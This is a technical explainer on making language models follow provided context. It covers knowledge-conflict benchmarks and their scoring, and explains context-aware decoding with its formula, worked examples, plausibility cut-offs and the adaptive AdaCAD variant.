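# Inference-time intervention and context-aware decoding as ways to make language models follow provided context

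## What following the provided context means and how it is tested

A large language model answers using facts it memorized during training and text in the prompt. Many applications depend on the prompt text. A search assistant, for instance, retrieves a document, places it next to the user's question and must base its answer on the document. When the document contradicts a memorized fact, which researchers call a knowledge conflict, the model may still give the memorized answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a passage naming Elon Musk as owner and chief executive of Twitter and asked who the chief executive was. The model answered "Jack Dorsey", which was correct when its training data ended, before the last quarter of 2021.

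Context-aware decoding tries to make a model follow a provided passage by comparing its predictions with and without the passage and amplifying the difference. Inference-time intervention adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. It was designed to make models more truthful, but later methods use the same technique to make them use their context.

### How a model produces the next token

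Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that many of these studies use). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total for each token is called the residual stream, and any vector the network computes along the way is called an activation.

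A layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its feed-forward block (MLP) works on the current token alone. In the notation of Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ at layer $l$:

$$x_{M,i}^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{Attn}_h\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = x_{M,i}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x_{M,i}^{(l)}\big)$$

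A passage early in the prompt can influence the answer only through attention heads, because only they move information between tokens. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can also change the stream by adding a vector.

After the last layer, the network turns the final token's vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z_y$ for token $y$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

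$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against every other token by about 2.7. The logarithm of a token's probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so papers use either logits or log-probabilities in their formulas. The program then takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats. In the Twitter example, the passage presumably raised the logit of "Elon", but not above that of "Jack".

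### Faithful answers and true answers

Faithfulness is agreement between the output and the provided context, whether or not the context is true. Truthfulness is agreement with the real world. For the Twitter question, the faithful answer was also the truthful one, because the passage was more up to date than the model. The two differ in an example from Anand and colleagues, where a passage describes the basketball player Kyle Korver as a center. Llama-3.1-8B replied that he "is actually a skilled shooting guard, not a center". This is true, but a test of faithfulness marks it wrong, even though the model had clearly processed the passage. In another of their examples, the passage claims that Batman originated in France and that the official language of France is Irish, and the model corrected only the second claim.

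Making a model more factual can make it worse at following the provided context. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied five methods for improving factuality to Llama 2 chat models, then asked questions whose answers depended on a counterfactual statement in the prompt. All five methods lowered accuracy, by more than 20% on average.

Faithfulness is also not always what a user should want. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues built a set of clinical questions from counterfactual trial evidence, where a model that follows its context could endorse a bad treatment. Most faithfulness tests do not address this problem and define the passage's answer as correct.

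What counts as success also depends on how the passage relates to the memorized answer. A counterfactual passage contradicts that answer, and it is the only kind where following the passage changes the answer. An ordinary passage states the true fact, which is usually the memorized one, so it mostly tests whether a method has broken something that already worked. An irrelevant or incomplete passage doesn't contain the answer, so a strictly faithful model should decline to give one. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a passage saying only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle and asked whether he founded Microsoft. The model said "yes" instead of the "I don't know" they wanted, though many users would have preferred "yes". *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) defines a faithful model as one that answers a question when the context is sufficient and abstains when the same question comes with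 insufficient context.

### How the tests are built

NQ-Swap is the most common test of knowledge conflict. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) describe its procedure in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* and apply it to Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with supporting passages. Their software finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location, then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from the dataset. For example, one altered passage about the First World War has the United States declaring war on Taiwan.

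Human graders found 84% of passages with such substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. The graders' own answers matched the intended answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the originals. A model may therefore miss some NQ-Swap items without ignoring the passage.

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, considered swapped passages too unrealistic, so they had GPT-4 write whole contradictory documents, a collection they called Macnoise. They wanted models to resist these false documents, whereas research on context-following aims to make models follow what they are given. The same documents test faithfulness if the scorer counts the document's answer as correct.

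ConFiQA goes beyond single facts. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, started from facts about popular entities in the Wikidata database, had GPT-4 write a description around each fact, and then replaced the fact's object with another of the same type. Its three subsets have 6,000 items each:

- QA asks about one altered fact.
- MR (multi-hop reasoning) asks a question that takes two to four steps, one of them altered.
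- MC (multi-conflicts) alters every step.

The passage in one MC item describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American citizen and Željko Komšić as the head of state of the United States. The question is who the head of state is in Moore's country of citizenship. The faithful answer is Komšić, and the memorized answer is Charles III.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) has 4,992 items of three types, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes the benchmark. In the first type, the context lacks the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". In the second, the context contains documents that disagree with each other, and the model should report a conflict. In the third, which is multiple-choice, the context states something false, and the model should answer according to the context.

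In MemoTrap, the provided context is an instruction and the start of a quote rather than a passage. For example, a model is told to write a quote that ends in the word "early" and is given the opening "Better late than". A model that writes "never" has completed the proverb instead of following the instruction. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) call this kind of failure a "strong prior" and list it among the reasons larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones.

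Summarization tests check whether a model adds claims that the article doesn't support, whether or not the article conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. XSum pairs news articles with one-sentence summaries, and factKB automatically scores whether a summary is consistent with its article. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), which introduced context-aware decoding, gives an example in which a model summarizing an obituary added an age and a "Westminister" connection that were not in the article.

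### How the tests are scored

The strictest common score is exact match. The scorer strips punctuation and filler words from the output and counts it as right only if what remains is identical to the expected answer. A model that replies in a full sentence fails even when the sentence is faithful. Many papers therefore also report $p_s$, the share of outputs that contain the substituted answer, and $p_o$, the share that contain the original one. From these Longpre and colleagues derived a ratio that measures reluctance to update:

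$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Papers usually abbreviate the memorization ratio as MR, which is also the name of a ConFiQA subset. Scores on the different measures can diverge widely for the same model. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt on swapped Natural Questions passages and measured $p_s = 59.0\%$ and $p_o = 32.1\%$, which gives a ratio of 35.2%, while exact match was 6.2%. The model's output contained the passage's answer more than half the time but rarely consisted of that answer alone.

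The ratio ignores outputs that contain neither answer, so a method that damages the model can appear to help. For example, if $p_o$ fell from 32% to 10% and $p_s$ fell from 59% to 30%, the ratio would improve to 25% even though the model followed the passage about half as often. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, also point out that a very low ratio may only mean that the model had not learned the original answer. To avoid this problem, Zhou and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly without a passage.

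String matching is also unreliable when an output contains both answers, as in "A shooting guard, not a center." Bi, Huang and colleagues therefore don't count an output as faithful if it negates the passage's answer or also contains the original answer, which makes ConFiQA scoring stricter than older scoring.

### How often models still override a passage

The problem has shrunk a great deal since 2023 for the strongest models, at least when the question is simple and the passage is short, but small open models still have it.

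Shi and colleagues measured an exact match of 9.6% on NQ-Swap for LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model without instruction training. The same model reached only 23.8% on Natural Questions with unaltered passages, so much of its failure on NQ-Swap had nothing to do with conflict between the passage and what the model had learned in training. The instruction-trained FLAN-T5 11B, whose training included Natural Questions, scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap.

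In late 2024, newer models seemed to be worse at following provided context. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Bi, Huang and colleagues found a reluctance ratio of 29.4% for Llama-2-7B-chat, 55.3% for the newer Llama-3-8B and 82.5% for GPT-4o. They concluded that more advanced models rely more on their own knowledge.

Measurements from 2026 do not support that as a general trend. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence of the form "The director of X is Y" before each of 450 factual questions. In a second condition, the model's own answer appeared in the conversation before the false sentence. In a third, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and not the document. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence. "Well-known" refers to the third of the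 questions whose subjects get the most Wikipedia views.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | After its own answer, well-known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

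When the prompt instead told the models to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time. The first column slightly overstates how well they follow the document, since without one they answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly and so often had no correct memory to override. Even on well-known subjects, though, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the lone sentence 98.7% of the time. DeepSeek's low figure in the second condition is partly due to hedging, because a quarter of its replies there gave neither answer.

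Jeripity Venkata suggests an explanation for the older disagreements: swapping an entity leaves the rest of the passage consistent with the original answer, which gives the model evidence against the swap, whereas a fluent false text does not. This could explain why GPT-4o appeared so resistant to provided context two years earlier. It also fits the design of ConFiQA, which changes one fact in an otherwise accurate description of a famous entity and counts the model's corrections as failures. However, the explanation is based on comparing earlier studies, not on an experiment that varied the quality of the text.

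*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six small open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The models averaged 56.9 on NQ-Swap and 76.0 on the same questions with the original passages. That 19-point gap is a better estimate of how much conflict lowers the score than the 43-point gap from a perfect score. Telling the models to follow the passage even when it contradicted their own knowledge raised the NQ-Swap score only to 60.3. On MemoTrap, the models ended the quote as requested 66.0% of the time.

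Frontier models still sometimes give their memorized answer when a document contradicts it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five of them multiple-choice questions that every model could answer unaided, and paired each question with a document arguing for a wrong option. The models mostly chose the document's answer, except on FaithEval, whose claims are the most blatantly false. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the memorized answer most often. Only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict, and for every model these were the responses most likely to keep the memorized answer. This looks more like recognizing and rejecting a false claim than like GPT-3.5's failure to pick up the new head of Twitter, but a faithfulness score does not distinguish the two.

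## Context-aware decoding: contrasting predictions with and without the context

A document can shift a model's predictions without changing its answer. Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. LLaMA answered "Two", which was right until December 2022. The document may well have made "Three" much more likely but still second to "Two". Context-aware decoding (CAD) moves the final prediction further in the direction that the document shifted it.

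### From two predictions to one formula

Write $x$ for the question, $c$ for the provided context and $y$ for a candidate next token. The model makes two predictions. One, $p(y \mid c, x)$, uses the context and the question. The other, $p(y \mid x)$, uses the question alone, so it reflects what the model memorized in training. (Both also depend on the part of the answer that the model has already written, which the formulas here leave out to keep them short.)

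Dividing the first prediction by the second shows how much the context changed the probability of each token. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the context and the token, a standard measure of association:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c, y \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction on the right compares how often the context and the token occur together to how often they would if they were independent. Its logarithm is zero when the context doesn't change the token's probability, positive when the context raises it, and negative when the context lowers it.

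The ratio alone would be a poor guide to the next token, because a token can become many times more likely and still be absurd. CAD therefore keeps the ordinary prediction and multiplies it by the ratio, raised to a power $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y \mid c, x) \left[ \frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)} \right]^{\alpha}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The products do not add up to 1, so the program divides each by their total. When $\alpha = 0$, the ratio has no effect and CAD is the same as ordinary decoding.

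Taking the logarithm of the product gives $(1+\alpha)\log p(y \mid c, x) - \alpha \log p(y \mid x)$. Since log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant that the softmax ignores, the final form needs only the two sets of logits:

$$\tilde p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid c, x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, rewrite this with $\tau = 1 + \alpha$, which makes the geometry easier to see:

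$$q_\tau(y) \propto p(y \mid x)^{1-\tau}\; p(y \mid c, x)^{\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0$ this is the prediction from memory, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the ordinary prediction with the passage. Values in between blend the two. CAD uses values above 1, so it extrapolates beyond the prediction with the passage, in the direction the passage moved it. This assumes that the passage should have moved the odds further than it did.

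The CAD formula also implies a condition for when CAD changes the preferred answer. Let $L$ be the memorized answer's lead over the passage's answer, in log-odds, when the model doesn't see the passage, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which adding the passage reduces that lead. CAD reduces the lead by $(1+\alpha)\Delta$, so the passage's answer ranks higher when $(1+\alpha)\Delta > L$. The passage alone must therefore close more than half of the gap at $\alpha = 1$, and more than two thirds at $\alpha = 0.5$. If the passage doesn't change the odds, $\Delta = 0$ and no value of $\alpha$ will help.

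### The decoding loop

CAD repeats the comparison for every token of the answer:

1. Prepare two prompts, one with the context and the question, the other with the question only.
2. Run the model on both and read off the logits for the next token.
3. Combine the logits with the formula above, then pick a token by greedy decoding or sampling.
4. Append that token to both prompts and return to step 2, until the model produces a token that ends the answer.

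Appending the token to both prompts keeps the two predictions comparable, because both are for the same position in the same answer. It also adds some of the passage's content to the second prompt as the answer grows. In the Twitter example, once both prompts end in "Elon", the model will probably predict "Musk" with near certainty from either one. The ratio is then close to 1, so CAD barely changes the prediction.

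Xu (2023) calculates the extra computation in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*. The question and the answer go through the model twice, but the passage, usually the longest part, goes through only once. With a passage of 1,000 tokens, a question of 20 and an answer of 10, the model processes 1,060 tokens instead of 1,030. Longer answers add more computation because each new token takes two passes. When Xu summarized news articles on a single graphics card, the time per token rose from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds. The alternative is to run both prompts, with and without the passage, as one batch, which uses more memory.

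### A worked example

Suppose the model gives the following probabilities for the first word of its answer about Argentina. The numbers are invented, and the example treats all other words as one token.

| | Two | Three | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the document | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Without the document | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ratio | 0.625 | 8 | 0.67 |
| CAD, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
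| CAD, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Ordinary greedy decoding picks "Two", even though the document made "Three" eight times as likely. At $\alpha = 1$, CAD multiplies each probability in the first row by its ratio, which gives scores of 0.3125 for "Two", 3.2 for "Three" and 0.067 for the rest. Dividing these by their total of 3.58 gives the last row. At $\alpha = 0.5$, CAD multiplies by the square root of the ratio instead, and the scores are 0.395, 1.131 and 0.082.

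In this example, the document closes about 92% of the gap between the two answers, so even a very weak contrast, with any $\alpha$ above roughly 0.09, puts "Three" first. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 makes "Three" look more certain but adds no information, because the 0.89 is computed from the same two predictions as the 0.70.

### Rare tokens and the plausibility cut-off

The same arithmetic can make a nonsense token the most likely one. Suppose that 0.01 of the "other" probability belongs to one stray token, such as a scrap of web formatting, whose probability without the document is 0.00001. The document has made it 1,000 times as likely. At $\alpha = 1$ its score is $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$, three times the score of "Three", and its normalized probability is about 0.74. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it scores below both real answers, but its probability still rises from 1% to about 17%, so sampling would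 choose it roughly one time in six.

In ordinary decoding, it makes no practical difference whether a useless token has a probability of 0.00001 or 0.001. CAD divides by the token's probability without the context, so this difference can change the answer.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, had met this problem before CAD existed. Their method compares a large model with a small one and favors tokens to which the large model gives a much higher probability. In one of their examples, a good continuation was "1961", with a probability of 0.1 under the large model. The token "NetMessage" had a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ under the large model and $8 \times 10^{-14}$ under the small one, and this ratio of nearly 40,000 gave it the highest score of all. Their remedy was a plausibility cut-off, which removes unlikely tokens before the comparison. Carried over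 to CAD, it keeps only the tokens in the set

$$V = \big\{\, y : p(y \mid c, x) \ge \beta \max_{w}\, p(w \mid c, x) \,\big\}$$

They set $\beta = 0.1$, so a token remains a candidate if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token. In the Argentina example, the threshold is 0.05, so "Two" and "Three" pass, but the stray token, with a probability of 0.01, does not. When they removed the threshold, MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

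CAD needs the cut-off less than their method does, because they scored a token by the ratio alone, whereas CAD also multiplies by the token's ordinary probability. At $\alpha = 1$, "NetMessage" would have scored about 0.0001 under CAD's formula, far below "1961". A rare token can score highest under CAD only if its ratio, raised to the power $\alpha$, is large enough to make up for its low ordinary probability. Shi and colleagues describe no cut-off.

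Such failures do occur in practice. When Jiang and colleagues ran the plain formula at $\alpha = 1$ on Mistral-7B, some outputs turned into rows of underscores, scraped copyright notices or just the word "Instructions:". Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, answering "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark". Llama-3-8B stopped too late. When asked which country has the most pyramids, it copied a whole sentence from the passage instead of just answering "Sudan". Jiang and colleagues attribute all these failures to extrapolation. The token that ends an answer has a logit like any other, so if the passage makes stopping slightly more or less likely, CAD exaggerates the change. A plausibility cut-off would help with the underscores, but it wouldn't reliably fix the length, since both stopping and continuing can be plausible.

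The cut-off can also remove the right answer. Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, contrast a model's prediction from the full text with its prediction from only the last few words. One of their test sentences describes ballad metre as less regular than "common ...", where the missing word is "metre". With the full text, GPT-2 ranked "sense" first at 9.0% and "metre" thirteenth at 0.6%. With the short text, "metre" had a probability of 0.00014%. Contrasting the two predictions raised "metre" to first place at 16.2%. A cut-off of 0.1 would have removed "metre" because its full-text probability was below the required 0.9%. The formula can't distinguish "metre" from a stray token that is also unlikely with the context and far more unlikely without it. Using the cut-off therefore assumes that such tokens are more often noise than answers.

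Contrastive methods still use the cut-off in 2026. *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts a positive prompt with a negative one, adopts it to prevent gibberish, as does *MACD* (2026), which applies CAD's formula to a video and an altered copy of it. But the cut-off makes the evidence for these methods harder to interpret. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that in models that answer questions about images, the cut-off alone improves sampled answers. It leaves so few candidates that sampling becomes close to greedy decoding, which often scores better on such tests. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) isolates this effect by sampling with the cut-off but without contrast. A test of CAD with a cut-off needs the same control, or at least a greedy baseline.

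### Earlier methods with the same subtraction

The idea of subtracting a prediction made without the input goes back at least to chatbots of 2015. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, had a model whose favorite reply to almost anything was "I don't know", including when the user asked its name. Such replies are likely whatever the user writes. They therefore chose the reply $T$ to a message $S$ that maximized

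$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

so that a reply lost points for being likely in general. CAD's score is a rescaled version of this. Dividing $(1+\alpha)\log p(y \mid c, x) - \alpha \log p(y \mid x)$ by $1+\alpha$ doesn't change which token comes first, and it gives $\lambda = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. For greedy decoding, then, CAD at $\alpha = 0.5$ subtracts a third of the comparison prediction and CAD at $\alpha = 1$ subtracts half. The method of *Contrastive Decoding* subtracts all of it, which CAD would reach only with an infinite $\alpha$.

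An early form of the rare-token problem also appeared in the chatbot work. Subtracting $\log p(T)$ penalizes fluent sentences along with dull ones, and some replies were ungrammatical. In theory this shouldn't happen when $\lambda$ is below 1, because the first term should lower an ungrammatical reply's score more than the second term raises it, but in practice it did. The errors tended to appear late in a reply, so the fix was to apply the subtraction only to the first few words.

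Coherence boosting applied the idea to general language models and explained why it might help them. In training, a model learns to predict words from contexts of every length, from a single word up to the maximum. Short contexts are easier to learn from, and passages where a distant word matters are rare, so the model may give distant text too little weight. One version of the method combines the predictions from the full and shortened text as $p_{\text{full}}^{1.5}\, p_{\text{short}}^{-0.5}$, which is CAD's formula at $\alpha = 0.5$ with the shortened text in place of the bare question.

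Malkin and colleagues tested coherence boosting on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is easy to guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. With boosting, the smallest GPT-2 outperformed an unboosted GPT-3 model about twenty times its size. The best weight on the subtracted prediction was 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 and only 0.2 for the largest GPT-3, so larger models needed less correction on this task.

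Researchers developed the same formula separately for image generation. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from noise and repeatedly estimating which part of it to remove. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the model makes this estimate with and without the user's description and combines the two. Shi and colleagues note that the combination has the form $(1+\alpha)\,\epsilon(x, c) - \alpha\,\epsilon(x)$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise estimate, $x$ the image and $c$ the description. They cite this method, along with the three text methods, as a forerunner of CAD.

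A month after CAD appeared, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied guidance from image models to language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. Their formula is equivalent to CAD's, with $\gamma = 1 + \alpha$. They explain that an image model needs special training to produce an estimate without a description, but a language model needs no retraining because it learns from finite stretches of text and can therefore continue a text whose beginning is missing.

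They amplified the whole prompt rather than a passage. Their results suggest that this helps when the clues are in the prompt, as in LAMBADA, but not when the model has to recall facts, as in TriviaQA. At $\gamma = 1.5$, LLaMA-7B improved from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA. All four LLaMA models got slightly worse on TriviaQA, with the 7B model falling from 56.0% to 52.7%.

*Context Steering* (He, Pandey et al., 2024) uses the formula for personalization. The context is a fact about the user, such as "I am a toddler". If the question is about Newton's second law, raising the strength makes the explanation more childlike. The paper also uses negative strengths. At $-1$ the context has no influence, and values between $-1$ and 0 weaken its influence. Weakening it helped when the context was long and mostly irrelevant. When the model was asked to paraphrase a tweet in the style of a user's earlier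 tweets, it scored best at $-0.5$. Very large strengths, positive or negative, produced fused words and fragments of other languages.

### The original experiments

In 2023, Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models, two each from the OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. Only the FLAN-T5 models were instruction-tuned. They used greedy decoding with $\alpha = 1$ for the knowledge-conflict tests and sampling with $\alpha = 0.5$ for summaries. The context $c$ was the passage or the article, except in MemoTrap, where $c$ was the instruction and $x$ was the opening of the proverb.

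The table gives exact-match scores for the larger model of each family, first with regular decoding and then with CAD. NQ is Natural Questions with unaltered passages.

| Model | MemoTrap | NQ-Swap | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

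CAD almost quadrupled LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap. (The paper's "2.9x" improvement is the gain divided by the starting score.) But LLaMA-30B with CAD still failed on more than 60% of the questions and scored far below FLAN-T5 without CAD. In these experiments, instruction training improved context-following much more than CAD did.

The three models without instruction training also improved on ordinary passages. LLaMA-30B gained 10 points on these, compared with 28 on NQ-Swap, so some of the NQ-Swap gain probably has little to do with overriding memorized facts. CAD seems to have made these models better at taking an answer from a passage, or at giving it in the short form that exact match requires. FLAN-T5, which had Natural Questions in its training data, had less to gain. On ordinary passages, the 11B model lost 3 points and the 3B model lost 1.5. Later tests on newer models found much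 larger losses than these 2023 tests did.

Shi and colleagues also report that the gain on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap grows with model size, based on seven OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They attribute this to larger models relying more on what they have memorized. That would fit with the opposite trend in coherence boosting, since the LAMBADA passages don't contradict anything the model knows. However, their own NQ-Swap results for the larger models are mixed. The gain shrank from 18.1 points for OPT-13B to 14.3 for OPT-30B, and from 22.1 to 20.7 between the two GPT-Neo models. It grew from 25.0 to 28.1 in the LLaMA pair and from 1.9 to 4.1 in the FLAN-T5 pair. The trend may hold from very small to medium-sized models but not reliably beyond them.

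In summarization, CAD raised the factKB score of all eight models on both news datasets. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. Regular decoding had added an age and a "Westminster" connection when summarizing the actor's obituary. The CAD summary named two of the actor's television series and included only information from the article.

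Xu repeated the summarization tests with eight models, most of them different from the original ones, at $\alpha = 0.3$. The factKB score on XSum rose for all eight. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose for six and fell slightly for the two FLAN-T5 models. Xu also tested summaries that had to answer a specific question, where a gain in consistency often came with a drop on another measure. On debate summaries, FLAN-T5 11B's factKB score rose from 33.9 to 43.0, while its word overlap with the human-written summaries fell from 20.6 to 16.2.

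In both sets of summarization results, the baseline was random sampling, a weakness that the conflict tests do not share. Sanchez and colleagues found that the kind of contrast CAD uses concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and a less random summary will usually contain fewer invented details even if the model relies no more on the article. Part of the factKB gain may therefore come from reduced randomness, and comparing CAD with greedy summaries would show how much. On NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding with and without CAD, so the gains there must come from the contrast itself.

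## Choosing the strength and the comparison prompt

CAD raises a token's score according to how many times likelier the passage makes it. If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 without the passage, the passage can make that answer at most 11% likelier. A wrong answer that appears in the passage can easily become ten times as likely, so CAD can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Later methods try to prevent this by varying the strength $\alpha$ or by changing the comparison prompt, whose predictions CAD subtracts.

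### How CAD breaks a correct answer

Suppose a model knows the right answer, and the passage agrees with it but also mentions another name. The numbers are again invented.

| | Right | Wrong | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Without the passage | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Ratio | 0.78 | 10 | 1.25 |
| CAD, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| CAD, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

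Ordinary decoding easily picks the right answer, but CAD picks the wrong one at any $\alpha$ above about 0.49, including $\alpha = 1$. The same calculation corrected "Two" to "Three" in the Argentina example, since the formula does not distinguish a helpful shift from a distracting one.

In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee and colleagues report cases where Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with ordinary sampling but not with CAD. One question asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, and the passage listed "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". CAD changed the model's answer from "Rashida Jones" to "Zooey Rice". For a question about when the US hockey team won the Olympics, CAD changed the answer from "1960" to "not provided".

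In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) call this kind of failure neutral regression, where the model replaces an answer it already had right even though the context adds nothing useful. Even without CAD, adding a passage to the prompt made all five models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. CAD makes the problem worse. On passages that restated the correct answer, Llama-3.1-8B was right 89.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 75.6% with CAD, as judged by GPT-4o-mini on meaning instead of exact wording.

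Their test also includes distractor passages, which are harder to interpret. For a question about when the Articles of Confederation took effect (March 1, 1781), the distractor gives 1780 as the year by which the states had ratified them and put the new government into operation. A model that answers "1780" is following its context, so this half of the test partly penalizes faithfulness.

In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) measured how much CAD lowers accuracy when the passage agrees with the model. They had Llama-3-70B answer 500 questions from memory, then wrote its answers into the passages. With CAD at $\alpha = 1$, accuracy on these passages fell from 88.2% to 64.0%, while on NQ-Swap it rose from 51.6% to 79.6%. CAD reordered the 20 most likely tokens about as much on agreeing passages as on conflicting ones. In theory, it should do nothing on agreeing passages, because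 they should leave the predictions almost unchanged and the ratio close to 1.

The loss is smaller in instruction-tuned models when the score gives credit for overlapping words. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found an average drop of 2.1 points on ordinary passages across six such models in *Accept or Repair*. Questions where the model's ordinary answer appeared in the passage contributed a loss of 3.4 points to that average, and the rest contributed a gain of 1.3. The loss was also larger when the model gave its answer a high probability without the passage, consistent with the example above.

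### Varying the strength

AdaCAD, the method of Wang and colleagues, recomputes $\alpha$ at every token from the distance between the two predictions. Writing $p$ for the prediction with the passage, $q$ for the one without and $m$ for their average, the strength is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{m(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}$$

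This is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. In the example above it is 0.07, far too little to reverse the order, so the right answer stays first. In the Argentina example it is 0.14, just above the 0.09 needed to put "Three" first. AdaCAD gets both right, but the two strengths are close. On real data, the highest strength within an answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on the passages with the model's own answers. For long answers, Wang and colleagues set a minimum strength of 0.3, because the first few words tend to be generic and produce little divergence.

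AdaCAD kept 86.4% accuracy on the agreeing passages, avoiding most of CAD's loss there, but it reached only 62.8% on NQ-Swap, giving up more than half of CAD's gain. Averaged over four models and six question sets, it scored 2.4 points above greedy decoding and 14.2 above CAD. But its advantage over greedy decoding depends heavily on NQ-Swap. For Llama-3-8B, AdaCAD averages 62.6% on the other five sets, and greedy decoding averages 62.9%.

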